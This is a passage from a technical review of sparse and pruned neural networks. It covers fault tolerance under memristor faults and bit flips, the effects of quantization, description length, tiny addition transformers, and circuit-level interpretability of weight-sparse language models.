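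Individual zeros can be useful even on hardware that stores them, because a cell stuck at zero does no harm if it was meant to hold zero. Yuan, Liao and colleagues studied this in simulated memristor crossbars in *Improving DNN Fault Tolerance using Weight Pruning and Differential Crossbar Mapping* (2021). They used two cells for each weight, one for positive and one for negative values. A "stuck-off" cell stays at its lowest conductance, which represents zero, and a "stuck-on" cell stays at its highest.

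If stuck-off faults have probability $P_0$ per weight, stuck-on faults have probability $P_1$, and a share $R$ of the weights is zero, the expected share of wrong weights is

$$P_0(1-R) + P_1$$

In this formula, greater sparsity reduces the number of wrong weights caused by stuck-off faults and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula ignores how much each weight matters. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy instead, pruning ResNet-18 to various sparsities on CIFAR-10 and simulating stuck-off faults in 1.6% of cases. The accuracy lost to faults fell as sparsity rose to 60%, then grew as sparsity rose further to 90%, the highest level they tried. They explain that when few weights are left, each one becomes important, so a fault that hits one does more damage. Accuracy without faults stayed high throughout, so a network can become more sensitive to faults well before pruning noticeably lowers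 its fault-free accuracy.

On ImageNet, a harder task, pruning 30% of the weights reduced the accuracy loss from faults by up to 2 percentage points. The best sparsity for stuck-off faults is therefore well below the extreme range, and it probably depends on how much larger the network is than its task requires.

Yuan and colleagues cite measurements in which stuck-on faults were 5.2 times as common as stuck-off ones. Pruning alone doesn't help with stuck-on faults, so by their formula, 90% sparsity would reduce the number of wrong weights by only about 15% at that ratio. A stuck-on fault can also turn a pruned weight that is still stored on the chip from zero into one of the largest weights in the layer.

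To solve this problem, they represented each weight as the difference between two cells and stored zero as two fully conducting cells, so that a stuck-on fault leaves a pruned weight unchanged. By the same formula with the two fault rates swapped, 90% sparsity would reduce the number of wrong weights by about 75%. In their tests, a pruned network stored this way lost 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 0.1% of cells failed, compared with 1.2 points for an unpruned network stored conventionally. The pruned network also tolerated almost ten times the failure rate, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of pruning from that of the storage scheme.

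Later circuit simulations suggest that the difference between stuck-on and stuck-off faults depends on how the two cells that represent a weight fail. *Stuck-at Faults in ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array and their Correction* (2024) reports that both kinds of fault reduce accuracy by similar amounts when the two cells stick at the same value. The weight is the difference between the cells, so it becomes zero in either case. Neither kind of fault should therefore change a pruned weight, which is already zero.

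### When a fixed share of the survivors fails

In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) found that pruning had no consistent effect on fault tolerance when the same share of surviving weights failed in every network. They trained a small digit classifier, with three convolutional layers and an output layer, for ten passes through MNIST and then five more on a mixture of ordinary images and images altered to deceive it. They removed between 20% and 80% of the weights by size, retrained the network, and then set a growing share of the surviving weights to zero at random.

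Without faults, every version classified about 98.3% of ordinary images correctly. The table shows accuracy after 40% of the surviving weights failed, as the mean and standard deviation over five runs. The altered images come from the stronger of two attacks.

| Sparsity before faults | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.4 ± 31.1 | 60.5 ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 80.9 ± 13.8 | 71.1 ± 10.6 |
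| 40% | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 81.1 ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 89.1 ± 7.0 | 79.0 ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 72.4 ± 17.0 | 54.8 ± 17.8 |

Moderately pruned networks did best, as in the memristor simulations, but the spread is too large to be confident about this. The difference between the dense and 80%-sparse networks on ordinary images is 2 points, with a standard error of about 16. Five runs are too few to rule out a large effect of pruning on fault tolerance in either direction. When 80% of the surviving weights failed, every version performed close to chance. Random removal had a similar effect on the adaptive sparse networks that Sulyok and colleagues tested.

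The heavy fault rate may also have hidden the benefit of redundancy. When each weight has a 40% probability of being zeroed, the mean squared error is about 0.16 for the dense unit, which has 100 weights, and 0.4 for the pruned unit. The pruned unit's error is only about 2.5 times the dense unit's, compared with 50 times when 1% of weights failed. With so many weights missing, the output is consistently too small, and averaging over more weights can't correct that.

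Dangarikar and Merkel pruned only networks trained on altered images. Even without pruning, this training made the network more sensitive to faults, and the difference became clear once more than 20% of the weights had failed. A pruned network trained on unaltered images might behave differently. The study's 80% sparsity is also far from extreme for digit recognition.

### Equal storage

The strongest claim in favour of sparsity comes from Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*. They derived the error that random bit flips should cause and then tested the prediction by simulation. Take a weight stored as a $B$-bit whole number, and let each bit flip independently with probability $p$. Flipping bit $k$ moves the weight by $2^k$, so that bit contributes $p(1-p)4^k$ to the variance of the error. Adding up all the bits gives

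$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta w) = p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}$$

The weight's own value doesn't appear. A unit with $k$ active inputs, meaning inputs that aren't zero, adds up $k$ such errors. If the inputs are of similar size, its expected squared error is proportional to

$$k\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta w) + k^2\,(\mathrm{E}[\Delta w])^2$$

The first term comes from independent errors, which partly cancel, and the second from any tendency of the errors to push in the same direction. Both shrink when fewer inputs are active.

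This formula covers inputs that are zero, whereas pruning removes weights. The argument still applies if the hardware doesn't store the pruned weights, since a missing connection can't contribute an error. But the argument also assumes that each stored step represents the same amount before and after pruning, and engineers usually scale the steps to cover the range of weights in a layer. If pruning makes the largest weight 100 times larger, as in the 100-weight unit, each step also becomes 100 times larger and the dense unit has the smaller error again. Real layers usually contain some large weights before pruning, so their range probably grows much less.

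Bacellar and colleagues compared networks of equal model size with sparsities from 0% to 99%, including in that size the extra space that sparse storage requires. The networks had one hidden layer and 32-bit weights, and were tested on small image, speech and machine-sound tasks with about 100 random trials per fault rate. Networks with at least 90% sparsity consistently kept their accuracy at higher fault rates than dense ones, and Bacellar and colleagues call sparsity "a dominant factor in resilience".

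Because the networks are the same size, the sparse one's advantage can't come from having less memory exposed to faults. The result fits what Timpl and colleagues found with noise, but ordinary pruning doesn't keep the size fixed, which limits both findings. The experiment also covers only flips in the weights, not in the stored positions of those weights, where an error would change which neurons are connected.

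A wide network can lose more accuracy to bit flips than a narrow one because it has more weights, even if it is no more sensitive to each flip. When Bacellar and colleagues flipped one bit in 100,000 on MNIST, a network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% accuracy, while one with 64 units was barely affected. They attribute this to errors accumulating in wide layers. But the wide network has about 813,000 weights and should have about eight flips in a top exponent bit, compared with about 0.5 for the narrow one. The narrow network therefore has a 60% chance of having no such flips, which may explain much of the difference.

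### Networks made of lookup tables

Bacellar and colleagues found far greater resilience in networks that have no weights. Each unit takes a few binary inputs and looks up its output in a table. With $K$ inputs, the table has $2^K$ one-bit entries. Training sets the entries directly, and the network chooses the class for which the most units in its last layer output a 1.

When a unit's outputs are stored in a lookup table, a flipped bit changes the output for just one combination of inputs. If the unit has six binary inputs and all combinations are equally common, the fault affects one case in 64. A fault in an ordinary weight affects the sum whenever the corresponding input isn't zero, and the error can be very large, whereas a faulty table's output is still either 0 or 1.

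The lookup networks lost about 2% accuracy with 10% of all bits flipped, and about 8% with 20% flipped. The MNIST version occupies 6 KiB, so 10% of its bits is about 4,900. The accuracy of conventional image networks with floating-point weights collapsed with 1% of bits flipped. Networks whose weights were all +1 or −1 tolerated only slightly more flipped bits before failing.

Sparse connections are only one reason for this resilience. The lookup networks also store single bits, limit every output to 0 or 1 and have few layers. They decide by a vote, so many tables can be wrong before the majority changes. The experiment can't separate these effects, but it shows that a network with few inputs per unit can still be very resilient to faults.

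Networks with an even number of layers regained much of their accuracy when every bit was flipped, especially the shallower ones. Flipping every bit in the first layer's tables inverts its outputs. The second layer then looks up the opposite address in an inverted table, which gives the original answer if opposite addresses held opposite values before the flip. Trained tables often have this property.

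### What each comparison holds fixed

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from giving the networks different numbers of faults.

| Held fixed | Study and highest sparsity | Pruned or sparse network compared with dense |
|---|---|---|
| One lost weight | Segee and Carter, 66% | About as tolerant |
| One bit flip | Ribes and colleagues, about 90% | Much less tolerant when weights are rounded |
| Radiation per hour | Vinck and colleagues, 80% of channels | About equal, or slightly better |
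| Stuck-off rate per cell | Yuan and colleagues, 90% | Better at moderate sparsity, with the least harm at 60% |
| Share of surviving weights that fail | Dangarikar and Merkel, 80% | No clear difference |
| Total storage | Bacellar and colleagues, 99% | More tolerant |

An engineer choosing between a dense network and its pruned version for the same device should normally compare them at the same fault rate per cell or per hour, because the device determines that rate. Comparing them at the same number of faults is better for learning how much a network depends on each surviving weight. In that comparison, results for the larger networks support the view that pruning makes individual weights more critical.

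Apart from the equal-storage test, none of these comparisons goes beyond about 90% sparsity. A maximum failure rate can still be calculated for the LeNet-5 with fewer than 1,500 of its 431,080 weights left. If each weight has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault, this network has no faults at least 98.5% of the time, so it fails at most 1.5% of the time even if every fault is fatal. The dense version would have about four faults on average and would need to survive each with a probability of more than 99.6% to be equally reliable. This limit does not apply to rounding, which can change every surviving weight at once.

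## Rounding the surviving weights, and how many digits they need

Quantization means rounding weights to a small set of allowed values so that they take fewer bits to store. It changes almost every surviving weight, but only by a small amount that an engineer chooses in advance. Copying out a pruned network's weights to two or three digits is much the same thing, so the damage from rounding also indicates how much detail a written description of the network needs.

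### What a rounding step costs

The usual procedure works on one layer at a time.

1. Find the layer's largest weight, ignoring its sign, and call its size $R$.
2. Divide the range from $-R$ to $R$ into equal steps. With $b$ bits per weight, a common step size is $D = R/(2^{b-1}-1)$, which gives 15 allowed values at 4 bits and 255 at 8 bits.
3. Replace each weight with the nearest multiple of $D$.
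4. Store the multiples as whole numbers, along with one copy of $D$.

Zero is always an allowed value, so pruned weights stay at exactly zero and only the surviving weights contribute to the damage. Each of these moves by at most $D/2$ in either direction. If the steps are small compared with the spread of the weights, every error in that range is about equally likely, and the average squared error is

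$$\frac{1}{D}\int_{-D/2}^{D/2} x^2\,dx = \frac{D^2}{12}$$

This plays the part of the variance $s^2$ in the formula for absolute noise, where the expected rise in loss is $s^2/2$ times the summed curvature. Substituting it gives

$$\text{expected rise in loss} \approx \frac{D^2}{24}\sum_{i\ \text{surviving}} H_{ii}$$

Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding step and so divides the increase in loss by about four. The table applies the formula to the Hessian traces that Sakamoto and Sato measured for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, assuming that the surviving weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

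| Bits per weight | Step size | Rise in loss at 90% sparsity | Rise in loss at 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Removing two bits per weight has a far larger effect than the extra pruning. Based on these figures, rounding is harmless to both networks at 8 bits but seriously harmful at 4 bits.

Rounding weights to an equally spaced grid produces absolute noise. Timpl and colleagues used relative noise, so their results are a better guide to floating-point formats, in which the gaps between allowed values grow with the values, than to such grids.

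### Where the estimate breaks down

Treating rounding errors as random noise works well in large models. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) trained language models with rounded weights and found that random noise with the same average squared error predicted the results almost perfectly. But the estimate can fail in several ways.

With coarse steps, any weight smaller than $D/2$ in magnitude becomes zero, so rounding prunes the network a second time. If a dense layer's weights follow a bell curve and the largest is four times their standard deviation, about 22% of them round to zero at 4 bits. Changes this large may also take the network outside the region that the Hessian describes.

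The errors can also be correlated. If the dense unit's 100 weights of 0.01 are rounded with a step of 0.008, every weight becomes 0.008, so the output falls from 1 to 0.8 and the loss rises by 0.02. The formula predicts a rise of 0.00027, about 75 times too little, because it assumes that the errors partly cancel. This is unlikely when the weights vary, but it can happen in a network that uses the same value in many places.

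The estimate is also less reliable for small networks. The formula gives an average over many random errors, but rounding a finished network to the nearest value produces the same errors every time, so they can only cancel across the weights. A LeNet-5 with 1,500 surviving weights has far fewer errors to average over than the dense version with 431,080, so the actual effect of rounding it could be much larger or smaller than predicted.

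### How pruning changes the grid

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights and keeps the largest one, so the range and step size don't change at first. But the surviving weights are larger than average, so the same rounding error is smaller relative to them. In the bell-curve example, the typical 4-bit error is 16.5% of the typical weight size in a dense layer, but only 7% of the typical size of a surviving weight after pruning to 95% sparsity.

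Pruning also leaves a gap on either side of zero. At 95% sparsity, the bell curve has no surviving weights within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, so four of the 15 values on the 4-bit grid go unused. An engineer could move these four values into the ranges where the surviving weights are.

Retraining can undo both advantages, because some surviving weights may shrink into the gap and the largest may grow. If the largest weight doubles, so does the step size, and rounding increases the loss four times as much at the same curvature. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether pruned networks are easier or harder to round.

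### Pruning and rounding together

In *Deep Compression* (2016), Han, Mao and Dally pruned image networks, retrained them and then made the surviving weights share a small set of values. AlexNet pruned to 11% of its weights began to lose accuracy at about the same number of bits per weight as the dense version.

Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* that pruning by size and then rounding never changes a layer's weights by more than the sum of the two separate errors. Rounding first can produce an error larger than that sum. For example, if the largest value on a 4-bit grid is 4.0, weights of 3.9 and 4.0 both round to 4.0, and pruning may then delete the larger original weight instead of the smaller one. The maximum error this can add grows with the number of deleted weights, so it is nearly twice as large at 95% sparsity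 as at 50%.

Their experiments support the same order. They pruned half of the 125 million weights in the language model OPT-125M and fine-tuned it. The dense model's perplexity was 27.65 (lower is better).

| Format | Rounding during fine-tuning | Pruned first | Rounded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | No | 30.46 | 39.04 |
| 8-bit | Yes | 33.51 | 37.48 |
| 6-bit | No | 32.51 | 41.97 |
| 6-bit | Yes | 36.20 | 40.86 |

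Pruning first gives better results in every row. The order matters much less for SparseGPT and Wanda, which score each weight partly by the inputs it receives.

Harma and colleagues also conclude that the errors from pruning and rounding usually compound, because the two together tended to raise perplexity by more than the sum of their separate effects. This comparison exaggerates the effect because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so an equal rise in loss adds more perplexity to a model that pruning has already made worse. Taking logarithms of their figures gives the rise in loss that 6-bit rounding caused in each model. Both sparse versions keep half their weights, but in the second, exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero.

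| Model | Dense | 50% sparse | 50% sparse, two in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.081 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.031 | 0.055 | 0.093 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.138 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.043 |

Pruning made two of the models more sensitive to rounding, left OPT-125M about the same and made LLaMA-3-8B less sensitive. The increase in sensitivity was largest with the stricter pattern, which often forces the method to delete a large weight because its neighbours are even larger.

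Harma and colleagues tested the image classifier ViT-B/16 at up to 75% sparsity. The last three columns show how many percentage points of ImageNet accuracy it lost to rounding.

| Sparsity | Accuracy before rounding | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.70% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 8.97 |
| 50% | 81.04% | 0.04 | 0.40 | 7.66 |
| 75% | 77.26% | 0.12 | 0.37 | 10.42 |
| 75%, three in four | 73.24% | 0.08 | 0.47 | 13.66 |

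At 8 and 6 bits, networks lost less than half a point from rounding at every sparsity. At 4 bits, the 50%-sparse network lost slightly less than the dense one, and the two sparsest networks lost more. Harma and colleagues rounded the signals between layers as well as the weights, so not all of this loss comes from rounding the weights. A sparsity of 75% is also far below the range where networks become small enough to read.

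### Rounding as a loss of effective size

Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, trained language models from scratch with rounded or sparse weights and found that both kinds of compression act like reducing the number of weights. A model with 4-bit weights did as well as an ordinary model with 92.3% as many weights. The figure was 70.2% at 2 bits and 46.6% at 1 bit. For sparse models, it was 87.1% at 50% sparsity and 62.2% at 75%.

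Rounding weights from 16 bits to 4 saves as much storage as removing three quarters of them, ignoring the space needed to record which weights remain, but it reduces the model's effective size much less. So when a model has to fit in a given space, it is probably better to reduce the digits per weight before removing many weights. Frantar and colleagues left open the effect of doing both.

Panferov and colleagues took up that question, training models with 30 to 200 million weights. They write the loss as

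$$A\,(N\rho)^{-\alpha} + B\,D_{\text{data}}^{-\beta} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights before pruning, $D_{\text{data}}$ is the amount of training data, and $\rho$ is the fraction of the model's size that remains effective. The other letters are constants. They call $\rho$ the representation's capacity, which differs from capacity as the number of nonzero weights. They found that they could predict $\rho$ from how accurately a number format reproduces random values from a bell curve. When they combined pruning and rounding, the two fractions simply multiplied:

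$$\rho_{\text{both}} = \rho_{\text{sparse}} \times \rho_{\text{rounded}}$$

The error in this rule was only about 0.01, except at 2 bits, where it was larger. If we apply the rule to Frantar and colleagues' figures, a model with 4-bit weights and 75% sparsity would have an effective size of $0.923 \times 0.622$, or 57.4%. Rounding reduces the effective size left after sparsity by 7.7%, the same share that a dense model loses.

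This is compatible with errors that compound slightly. By the loss formula, rounding raises a sparse model's loss $\rho_{\text{sparse}}^{-\alpha}$ times as much as a dense model's. If $\alpha$ is about 0.3, that is a modest 15% more at 75% sparsity.

But these models had rounded weights throughout training, so they could adapt to the grid. Harma and colleagues mostly rounded after training, which is a better test of how sensitive a finished set of weights is. Anyone describing an existing network also has to round it afterwards. The scaling laws instead show how good a network can be if it uses few weights and few digits from the start.

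### Precision as description length

The link between sharpness and the number of digits weights need is older than modern pruning. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) proposed training a network to keep both its errors and the description length of its weights, the number of bits needed to specify them, small. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) applied the idea to the shape of the loss. In a flat minimum, many nearby weight values work equally well, so rough values are enough, while a sharp minimum needs more digits per weight.

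The number of extra digits follows from the rounding formula. Let each weight have its own step $D_i$. Specifying a value between $-R$ and $R$ to that precision takes about $\log_2(2R/D_i)$ bits, and the rounding raises the loss by about $D_i^2H_{ii}/24$. Now look for the steps that use the fewest bits for a given total rise in loss. Making a step 1% finer takes the same number of bits for every weight, but it reduces the loss most for the weight with the largest $D_i^2H_{ii}$. The best arrangement therefore makes $D_i^2H_{ii}$ equal for all weights, so that $D_i$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{H_{ii}}$. This gives

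$$\text{bits for weight } i = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}\log_2 H_{ii}$$

Doubling a weight's curvature therefore costs half a bit. A hundredfold increase costs 3.3 bits, or one decimal digit.

Counting bits also avoids the rescaling objection that Dinh and colleagues raised. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by $\alpha$ multiplies their range by $\alpha$ and divides the curvature by $\alpha^2$, so the acceptable step is also multiplied by $\alpha$. The number of steps in the range, and therefore the number of bits, stays the same.

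Sakamoto and Sato's traces show that, with ordinary training, the total curvature rose by 15% to 78% between 90% and 95% sparsity. If every weight uses the same rounding step, the range of the weights stays the same, and the total rise in loss is fixed, each surviving weight needs only 0.1 to 0.4 extra bits. Going from 90% to 95% sparsity also removes half of the remaining weights, so if each weight needed 4 bits before, the total number of bits for their values falls by 45% to 49%.

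### Counting the bits

A sparse network's description must record the positions of the surviving weights as well as their values. For example, a dense network of 100,000 weights at 4 bits each takes 400,000 bits, while a pruned version with 1,000 surviving weights at 8 bits each takes 8,000 bits plus the bits needed to record their positions.

| | Dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 400,000 bits | 8,000 bits |
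| Positions | none | about 8,100 bits |
| Total | 400,000 bits | about 16,100 bits |

The positions take about 8,100 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 1,000 positions out of 100,000. The pruned network's description is about 25 times shorter, even though each value has twice as many bits. The four extra bits per weight would offset a 256-fold increase in curvature but add only 4,000 bits to the total. The saving would disappear only if each surviving weight needed about 392 bits. Sharpness on the scale that researchers have measured therefore barely reduces the saving from pruning.

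For the LeNet-5 with 1,500 of its 431,080 weights left, storing the positions of those weights takes about 14,400 bits, and storing their values at 8 bits each takes 12,000. More than half of the description therefore records which connections remain. A reader can draw and label these connections more easily than the values, and rounding doesn't change them unless it sets a weight to zero.

The length of a description limits how much a reader has to check, but it doesn't show whether the parts have roles that anyone can name. A list of 1,000 positions and values may be short and still have no pattern that a person could put into words, much as a compressed file looks like noise. A longer description can be easy to follow if it repeats one simple arrangement many times.

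### Rounding to simple values

A stricter form of rounding keeps each surviving weight's sign but replaces its size with the average for its layer, so that every weight in a layer is −1, 0 or 1 times the same number. Measuring accuracy without retraining then tests whether differences in size matter. If accuracy holds up, each unit's sum can be described simply as adding some inputs and subtracting others. If accuracy collapses, one can try whole numbers from −3 to 3 to see how many distinct sizes the network needs.

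Retraining after the rounding would test a different question, whether some discrete network can do the task. Frantar and colleagues' 1-bit models do as well as ordinary models that have 46.6% as many weights, which shows that discrete weights can work if training uses them throughout. The lookup-table networks of Bacellar and colleagues are discrete by design. Neither result shows that ordinary training followed by pruning produces a discrete solution.

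Magnitude pruning makes the test easier to pass. If weights follow a bell curve and pruning keeps the largest 5%, most of the survivors are only slightly above the cutoff. Giving them all the same size while keeping their signs changes them by about 14% of their typical size. Rounding the dense layer to three values changes its weights by 44%, even with the best choice of values. A pruned network can therefore pass because the cutoff left weights of similar size, even if training found nothing discrete. The simple description of the pruned network would still be accurate, but it would be weak evidence that the dense network works in a discrete way. However, retraining may spread the sizes out again before anyone applies the test.

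The sparse networks of Sulyok and colleagues would probably fail a test that replaced the size of each weight with the average for its layer, since shuffling weights within groups of similar value quickly lowered their accuracy. Replacing a set of sizes with their average produces half the average squared error of shuffling them, but the sizes vary more across a whole layer than they did within those groups.

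### Ten-digit addition with very few parameters

Some of the smallest networks that do a complete task come from AdderBoard, a contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer, the design behind most language models, that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. They may train the weights or set them by hand. The first two trained entries had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, but by April 2026 the smallest trained entry had 62 and the smallest hand-set one had 10. These networks are small mainly because they use the same number in several places, and the contest counts a reused number only once.

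A network with few parameters can still need high precision. The contest page lists the hand-set entries with 33 and 36 parameters as using 64-bit arithmetic. The 36-parameter entry sets one parameter to the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.302585, so that each digit counts for ten times the next one. Holding a ten-digit number in one sum takes about 33 bits, but the standard 32-bit format keeps only 24 significant bits. The parameter also needs several digits. If it were 2.3, each digit would count for only 9.974 times the next one, and 9,999 would come out larger than 10,000.

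At 64 bits each, 36 parameters take 2,304 bits, while the 62 trained parameters would take 1,984 bits at 32 bits each, so the network with fewer parameters can take more bits to describe. But Papailiopoulos reports no tests at lower precision, and the page doesn't list the ten-parameter entry as needing 64 bits. The need for high precision seems to come from certain designs rather than from small size alone.

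*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026), a self-published report that credits an AI model as coauthor, describes a trained network with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right. Its learned values don't look like small whole numbers. For example, the five that set the strength of its internal signals are 3.64, 3.38, 3.18, 3.57 and 14.92. Rounding these to whole numbers would raise some and lower others, by up to about 12%. The network represents the ten digits as points on an arc, about 7.7° apart, and picks the digit whose direction best matches its output. An error of more than about 3.9° can therefore produce the wrong digit, so whole-number rounding could plausibly break the network, though Zarechnev and Claude didn't test this.

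Ten of the 57 parameters are also each used in three parts of the calculation, so a rounding error in one of them affects all three at once. The cost formula does not account for this kind of correlated error.

Yet parts of this network are easy to describe. It represents the ten digits as points at equal intervals along an arc, so the radius of the circle, the starting angle and the spacing between neighbours fix all ten positions. This description is clear even though the radius is 11.07 and the spacing is 7.7°. A network that fails the rounding test may still have a simple structure, given by a formula instead of a list of ones and zeros.

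## What has been read from sparse networks, and whether the same structure can be found again

When someone reads a sparse network, "stability" can mean three things. Functional stability means that the network still gives the right outputs after its weights change slightly. Experiments with noise, faults and rounding measure this kind of stability. Descriptive stability means that a written account of the network stays true after such a change. Recurrence means that starting again with another dataset, pruning run or random seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights) leads to the same account.

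A network can have any one of these without the others. Suppose a unit detects closed loops in handwritten digits, and noise raises the level at which it switches on. The network may then misread many eights, but "detects closed loops" still describes the unit. Another network might tolerate a lot of noise even though other networks do the same task in different ways.

### Training a transformer to be sparse

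Pruning a trained network doesn't seem to make its units easier to interpret. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, used the lottery-ticket method to prune ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet, and counted the units that respond to a concept people can identify. Pruning never raised the count, which stayed the same until they had removed so many weights that accuracy began to fall. The count doesn't measure how easily someone can trace the connections between units, which is where sparsity should help most.

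Gao and colleagues instead made their language models sparse during training. The models are small transformers trained to predict the next token, or piece of text, in Python code. After every training step, the method sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It starts with a dense model and keeps fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training. A removed connection can return if a later step makes its weight large enough. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights gives each unit fewer connections, and this improved the model's predictions and made its circuits simpler.

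Each model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the prediction according to the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. The method also limits the signals inside the model so that about one in four is nonzero at a time. These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the largest models.

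### From a model to a circuit

Even a very sparse language model has far too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part, or circuit, that does one simple task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Each node in a circuit is a neuron or a channel that carries a signal, and each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

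1. Give every node a switch. When the switch is off, the node's signal stays fixed at its average over the training text.
2. Train the switches, leaving the weights alone, to keep the task loss low while using as few nodes as possible.
3. Choose the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
4. Adjust the scale and offset of the final scores, because the reduced model is often badly calibrated.

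They applied the same extraction method to a sparse and a dense model that predicted general text about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss.

Two tests check whether a circuit matters to the model. The first fixes every node outside the circuit at its average. The model can still do the task, which suggests the circuit is sufficient, but the extraction method selected circuits for exactly this property. The second test fixes only the circuit's own nodes. Performance falls severely, which suggests the circuit is necessary. This is stronger evidence because the method didn't optimise for it.

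### How one model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses an attention head, the part of a transformer that copies information, called values, from earlier tokens. A head computes a query at the current token and a key at each earlier one, and it copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

The first layer contains two neurons that respond to an opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it distinguishes the two types. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string the head attends to the opening mark, copies its type and raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

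Most of this account also holds on ordinary text. Some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others also respond to unrelated things. The components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Replacing the query with a true constant raised the loss on general text by 0.000026, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good simplification, but it loses about a sixth of what the head contributes.

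Gao and colleagues analyzed only three circuits in this detail. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The circuit for nested lists measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full, unpruned model does make this mistake. Dense models of similar ability make it too, which suggests that they measure depth in a similar way.

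### A rule for each weight

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore asked when a single weight matters across all the text a model handles. They set the weight to zero, ran the model and measured how much its prediction changed at every token. They then gave a second language model the places where the prediction changed most, and it wrote up to 100 candidate rules. Each rule was a short Python function that predicts from the nearby tokens whether the weight matters. A typical rule is "the current token is `import` or `from`".

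To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then did the reverse. If $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the model's normal loss, $\Delta$ is the rise in loss when the weight is gone everywhere, $\mathrm{CE}_f$ is the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies and $\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}$ is the loss when it works only elsewhere, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f} - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta}$$

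For example, suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. A rule that picked tokens at random would score about the share of tokens it picked, so it couldn't pass with a share limited to 0.5.

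A rule might still describe quirks of the text that inspired it, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored it again on new text. Their strictest figure required a reliably high average score across ten separate samples of new text. They tested the sparse code model of Gao and colleagues, a standard dense model called Pythia-70m, and the sparse and dense models that Drori (2026) trained on simple stories in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

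| Model | Rule passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights. They vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, though the four models always come out in the same order. They also depend on which tokens a rule can use. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing the rule to use up to eight earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83.

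Part of the gap between sparse and dense models probably comes from redundancy. Removing one weight from a dense model rarely changes the loss by as much as 0.0001, and such small effects are hard to separate from measurement noise. Some dense weights might have clear roles that this test can't detect. But the redundancy that lets a dense network lose any one weight with little effect would also make it hard to say what each weight does.

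Even a reliable rule says only when a weight matters. It does not say what the weight contributes at those moments, or how strongly.

### Nobody shook the weights

None of these studies of language models tested whether its descriptions survive a small weight change. Gao and colleagues, Drori, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim all removed parts of their networks, either by holding nodes at fixed values or by setting weights to zero, but none added noise to the weights or rounded them. Gao and colleagues did round the node outputs, replacing each with one of two values. This worked for many tasks, although the results were noisy, and one node in the nested-list circuit clearly needed three values.

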